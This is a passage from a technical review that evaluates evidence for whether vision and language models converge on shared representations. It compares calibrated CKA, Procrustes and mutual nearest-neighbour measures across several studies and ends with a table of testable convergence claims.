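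In their main experiment, they ran language models on Wikipedia captions and vision models on the matching images, then scored each pair of models with mutual k-NN, which measures how many nearest neighbours the two models share. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, scored higher than other vision models, but their scores fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification. More detailed captions also raised the scores. Language models that shared more neighbours with the vision model DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

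Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another. They grouped the models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks and found that the models in the best group were the most alike. This is weaker evidence, because the best models may also share training methods, which could make them alike whatever their ability.

The highest score between language and vision models was 0.16. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, chance would give about 0.01. The models therefore share far more neighbours than unrelated models would, but more than eight in ten still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain. A rising trend can support the claim that models are converging, but a score of 0.16 doesn't show that they are close to a shared representation.

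### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models with several measures. They paired 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, and for each of the 204 pairs they kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then calibrated the scores against shuffled inputs, repeating the layer search for each shuffle. The table gives the Pearson correlation between a pair's similarity and the language model's capability rank.

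| Measure | Model pairs | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, 10 neighbours | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, 100 neighbours | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibrating Procrustes distance is slow, so Gröger and colleagues used only the four DINOv2 vision models, which left 48 pairs. The smaller pool probably doesn't explain the fall. On the same 48 pairs, the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA when the activations are centred, fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

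Before calibration, every measure in the table showed the models converging. A researcher who found the trend with linear CKA and checked it with Procrustes distance would have found it again, because width and layer search can make models look more similar on both measures. Agreement between two measures is poor support for a trend if they share a bias that grows with model size. Mutual k-NN is a better check because its chance baseline doesn't depend on width.

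Gröger and colleagues conclude that the convergence seen with global measures largely disappears, not that global similarity does. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both global and neighbourhood measures, so vision and language models share some global structure. But the evidence that they share more of it as the language model improves is now weak.

A correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, but it is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 language models. If each model counted as one independent observation, the 95% interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.81, and the interval for mutual k-NN's 0.84 would run from about 0.51 to 0.95. The fall for linear CKA is more certain than these wide intervals imply, because the same models appear before and after calibration. Even so, the results are compatible with both no global trend and a fairly strong one.

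The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. Debiasing already removes the average inflation from width, but a trend of 0.65 remained until calibration reduced it to −0.01. That drop must come from the shuffled thresholds, which also account for layer search and chance fluctuation. For Gaussian layers and 1,024 inputs, those two effects should raise the best score by less than 0.01, which seems too little to explain the drop. Real layers may fluctuate more because a few inputs or directions dominate them, but Gröger and colleagues don't separate the contributions.

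Calibration could also hide part of a real trend. The calibrated score can understate the true CKA of two layers that differ in width, and larger language models are usually much wider than the vision models, so calibration would lower the scores of the most capable models the most. Plotting debiased CKA at fixed relative depths, without a layer search, would show whether global similarity still rises when neither width nor the search can cause the increase.

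The neighbourhood result is more robust. Two related measures, cycle k-NN and CKNNA, gave almost the same correlations before and after calibration. Cycle k-NN checks whether a step to a neighbour in one network, followed by a step to a neighbour in the other, can lead back to the starting input. CKNNA applies CKA only to inputs that are neighbours in both networks. The trend also persisted at significance levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, and when Gröger and colleagues replaced the capability ranking with a continuous measure of how well each model predicts text.

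A similar pattern appeared with 1,024 captioned videos. Calibrated CKA between video and language models showed no trend with capability. Mutual k-NN rose with language-model capability for the two larger video models, but the two smaller ones had low scores with every language model. A trend in one modality may therefore appear only if the model in the other modality is good enough.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

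Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks are converging to shared neighbourhoods, meaning that they increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other but not about how close they are.

If two networks converged completely at the global level, their representations would differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, so every input would have the same neighbours in both. Shared neighbours do not imply global convergence, because groups of similar inputs can stay intact while moving relative to one another, as in Wu and Khosla's 20-point simulation.

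The implication holds for exact convergence but not for every step towards it. Representation B, for example, lost most of A's neighbours even though its CKA with A was near 1. Neighbour overlap may therefore fall even as CKA rises.

The evidence that distances don't converge is weaker than the evidence that neighbours do. For distances, Gröger and colleagues rely on CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which should respond to exact distances between close inputs. At a bandwidth of 0.1, raw scores were near 1 but calibrated scores were about zero. But this kernel was probably too narrow to compare distances at all, like the one that failed to detect the shift between two cubes of points. If each input's activations have length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' method, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 get a kernel value of only 0.00005.

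At a bandwidth of 0.5, the same two inputs get a kernel value of 0.67, so the test is more informative. Gröger and colleagues did find agreement above chance at this bandwidth. It rose with capability at first, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest models. Networks do seem to agree somewhat about distances, but this agreement doesn't increase as steadily as neighbour overlap. CKNNA can't show whether networks agree about distances, because its score rises when they share more neighbours, even if they disagree about how far away those neighbours are. A more direct test would correlate the distances that two networks assign to only the neighbours they share.

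The trend also depends on the number of neighbours. It was clearest with 10 neighbours, while with 100 the scores levelled off among the larger models. So the claim applies best to an input's very closest neighbours, about 1% of the inputs in this experiment.

### Close and distant inputs among language models

Wu and Khosla appear to report the opposite. In October 2026 they compared 16 language models, ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, on 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text. They compared the models' next-to-last layers, using the version of RSA that can be adjusted from local to global comparisons. Agreement averaged about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 50 sentences, about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 2,000, and about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences.

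These results don't contradict those of Gröger and colleagues, as Wu and Khosla point out. Gröger and colleagues measured whether similarity between language and vision models rises as the language models improve, while Wu and Khosla measured how much language models agree at each scale. Both findings could hold in the same models, for example if local agreement rose from 0.05 to 0.15 across a series of models while global agreement stayed at 0.53.

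The two local scores also differ, because mutual k-NN counts shared neighbours and ignores their distances, whereas Wu and Khosla's local RSA score compares distances among close inputs. If networks share neighbours but order them differently by distance, mutual k-NN can be high while local RSA is low. This pattern would fit the Aristotelian hypothesis, at least among language models.

However, the way the local score selects pairs could produce much of the gap. Restricting the range of a variable lowers its correlation with another. Suppose two models' distances follow a bivariate normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.53 over all sentence pairs. Keeping only the 0.5% of pairs closest in one model, with their ranks unchanged, lowers the correlation to about 0.15, even though the relationship between the models is the same throughout.

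Wu and Khosla keep a pair if its sentences are close in either model. This lowers the score further, because many of the selected pairs are close in one model and at an ordinary distance in the other, which creates a negative correlation. Assuming all sentences have equally close neighbours, two unrelated models would score about −0.6 in small neighbourhoods, and the two models in the bivariate example would score about −0.25. By this estimate, 0.10 is higher than equal agreement at every distance would produce.

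A local score of 0.10 doesn't show that local agreement is strong, and without a baseline nobody can tell whether it is high or low. In real models, some sentences are isolated and others are in crowded regions. A sentence that is isolated in both models adds large distances to both lists of distances, which raises the local score even if the models disagree about the order of its neighbours.

Wu and Khosla report neither scores for shuffled inputs nor a control for the narrow range. They point out that the local score exceeds the global one in their simulation with rearranged classes, so the definition doesn't force scores to rise with neighbourhood size. But the points within each class are exact copies in that simulation, so it doesn't show what happens when two models agree only partly, and about equally well at every distance.

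Their second weighting scheme provides better evidence. It includes every pair but gives more weight to those that are close in both models. Each pair's weight is the product of one factor from each model, so unrelated models would score about zero. Agreement was again low when the weights were concentrated on close pairs, and it rose as the weights were spread more evenly. The rule for selecting pairs therefore can't explain the whole gap, although the narrow range of distances could still lower these scores.

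In another experiment, they generated groups of 50 sentences that share a property, rather than selecting by distance, and computed ordinary RSA within each group. Agreement was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning and 0.52 among different wordings of the same task, compared with 0.48 among unrelated sentences. It fell to 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. Language models can therefore agree about fairly fine distinctions, which counts against a general rule that they agree only about broad topics. This doesn't remove the local gap, because sentences with the same meaning aren't necessarily close in a model's representation.

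Some of the agreement among language models doesn't depend on meaning. RSA was 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words and 0.31 for shuffled lists of made-up words. Made-up words describe no events, so a shared model of reality can't easily explain the agreement on them, though similar processing of spelling and length might. Agreement was higher for natural sentences, so meaning may also contribute. A study of convergence could use such lists as a second baseline alongside shuffled inputs.

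### Convergence without shared reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models are most alike on the problems they most often solve, as one would expect if similarity came from an accurate shared model of the world. They gave 800 problems in science, common sense, mathematics and truthfulness to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sorted the problems by how many models answered correctly and compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem.

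The average linear CKA was 0.897 on the problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.645 to 0.584, so the result doesn't depend on CKA alone. The gap was similar for two models with more than 70 billion parameters.

The pattern varied greatly between subjects. The hard problems had higher CKA than the easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 in truthfulness and only 0.007 in common sense, but lower CKA by 0.122 in mathematics. A simple average over the four subjects gives a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.067 for the pooled problems, so part of the pooled gap may come from a different mix of subjects among the hard and easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods lead to the right answer in mathematics, so successful models have to work alike, but acknowledge that they proposed this explanation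 after seeing the results.

They also split each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently. Researchers who base a claim of convergence on the best-matching layers could miss this difference, because their search would favour the earlier layers.

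The CKA scores mean little without calibration, because the hard and easy groups contain only 201 and 224 problems while the layers have thousands of neurons. Randomly initialised models scored 0.864 with one another, and trained models only 0.612. Usama and Chang take this as a sign that much of the similarity comes from architecture. This is plausible, since random networks can preserve similarities already present in the inputs. But wide random layers may also have a higher chance baseline than trained ones. Shuffling the problems would distinguish these explanations.

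The small difference in the number of problems can't explain the whole gap between the hard and easy groups, and the neighbour overlap expected by chance is only about 0.02 here. So the finding that success doesn't always bring similarity is better supported than any individual CKA value. This finding limits the Platonic hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because Huh and colleagues predict that more capable models will be more similar to each other, not that a given set of models will be more similar on the problems they can solve.

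### Differences that may not be errors

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, accept that networks and brains share representations but dispute the reason. They argue that representations are alike when systems develop under similar constraints, such as their senses, goals, training data and architecture. They expect partial agreement, with some systems sharing some representations. "Umwelt" is biologists' term for the part of the world that an organism can perceive and act on. For example, bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't, and neither species has the better model of reality, because each has what it needs.

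The two hypotheses differ most in how they explain dissimilarity. If all good systems approach one best representation, the remaining differences should be errors that shrink as systems improve, but if constraints determine representations, some differences should be systematic and persist among equally capable systems. Bosch and colleagues cite differences between species and between people from different cultures. They also note that many vision networks recognise objects by texture, whereas humans rely on shape, and that better performance doesn't always make a network more like the brain.

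Much of this review of existing findings concerns sensory organs or behaviour. Differences between a bee's eye and a human's are poor evidence against a hypothesis about networks that receive plentiful information and perform many tasks. Huh and colleagues already allow that systems with different information, or with a narrow purpose, might not converge. The differences between vision networks are more relevant. RSA and CKA separated families of networks that had all learned from the same photographs, which suggests that architecture and training method cause systematic differences. Linear predictivity separated the same families much less well, so how systematic the differences look depends on the measure.

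Some of Huh and colleagues' evidence fits both the Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses. More detailed captions make language models more like vision models. This could happen because both are approaching the same reality, or because the captions give them more information in common. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers could train equally capable networks under different constraints and increase their size. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the differences between families will shrink, while the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that many will remain.

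### A testable claim of universality

The claim that networks learn the same representations is too vague to test, because one measure can support it while another contradicts it on the same activations. A testable version has to specify the measure, the inputs, the layers, the set of models and the chance baseline, along with a second measure that would count against the claim if it gave a conflicting result.

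The right second measure for checking a claim of convergence depends on what the networks are supposed to share. For shared neighbours, it could be another neighbourhood measure or the same one with a different number of neighbours. For shared global geometry, debiased CKA and calibrated Procrustes distance should both show the trend, since they weight large components differently. A claim about shared information needs regression tested on new inputs, with random networks as a control. Measures with different invariances don't all have to agree. For example, networks can share neighbours despite a low CKA, but a low CKA contradicts the claim that they share the geometry of reality.

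The best-supported result comes from comparing 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images. The highest calibrated mutual 10-NN score over all layer pairs rises with language-model capability, and so does the cycle k-NN score. A near-zero correlation between capability and either score would have refuted this result. The table applies the same standard to the main claims.

| Claim | Rival measure | Chance baseline | Meets the standard? |
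|---|---|---|---|
| Better language models share more neighbours with vision models (Huh and colleagues; Gröger and colleagues) | Cycle k-NN and CKNNA agree | Shuffled inputs, including layer search | Yes, for this pool |
| Better language models share more global geometry with vision models | Procrustes distance and CKA both lose most of the trend | Shuffled inputs, including layer search | No |
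| Networks share neighbours but not distances (Gröger and colleagues) | No direct comparison of distances between shared neighbours | Shuffled inputs | Only the part about neighbours |
| Language models agree less about close inputs than about distant ones (Wu and Khosla) | A second weighting scheme agrees | None | Not yet |
| Language models are more alike on problems they fail (Usama and Chang) | Neighbour overlap agrees | None for the CKA scores | Partly, and not in mathematics |

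Even the claim in the first row has a narrow basis. The language models tested come from three families released in 2022 and 2023, and all the measures that support the claim depend on nearest neighbours. The trend it describes also occurs at a low level of overlap. A stronger test would use current models from more families, leave out one family at a time, and check whether the trend holds at fixed layers as well as at the best-matching ones.
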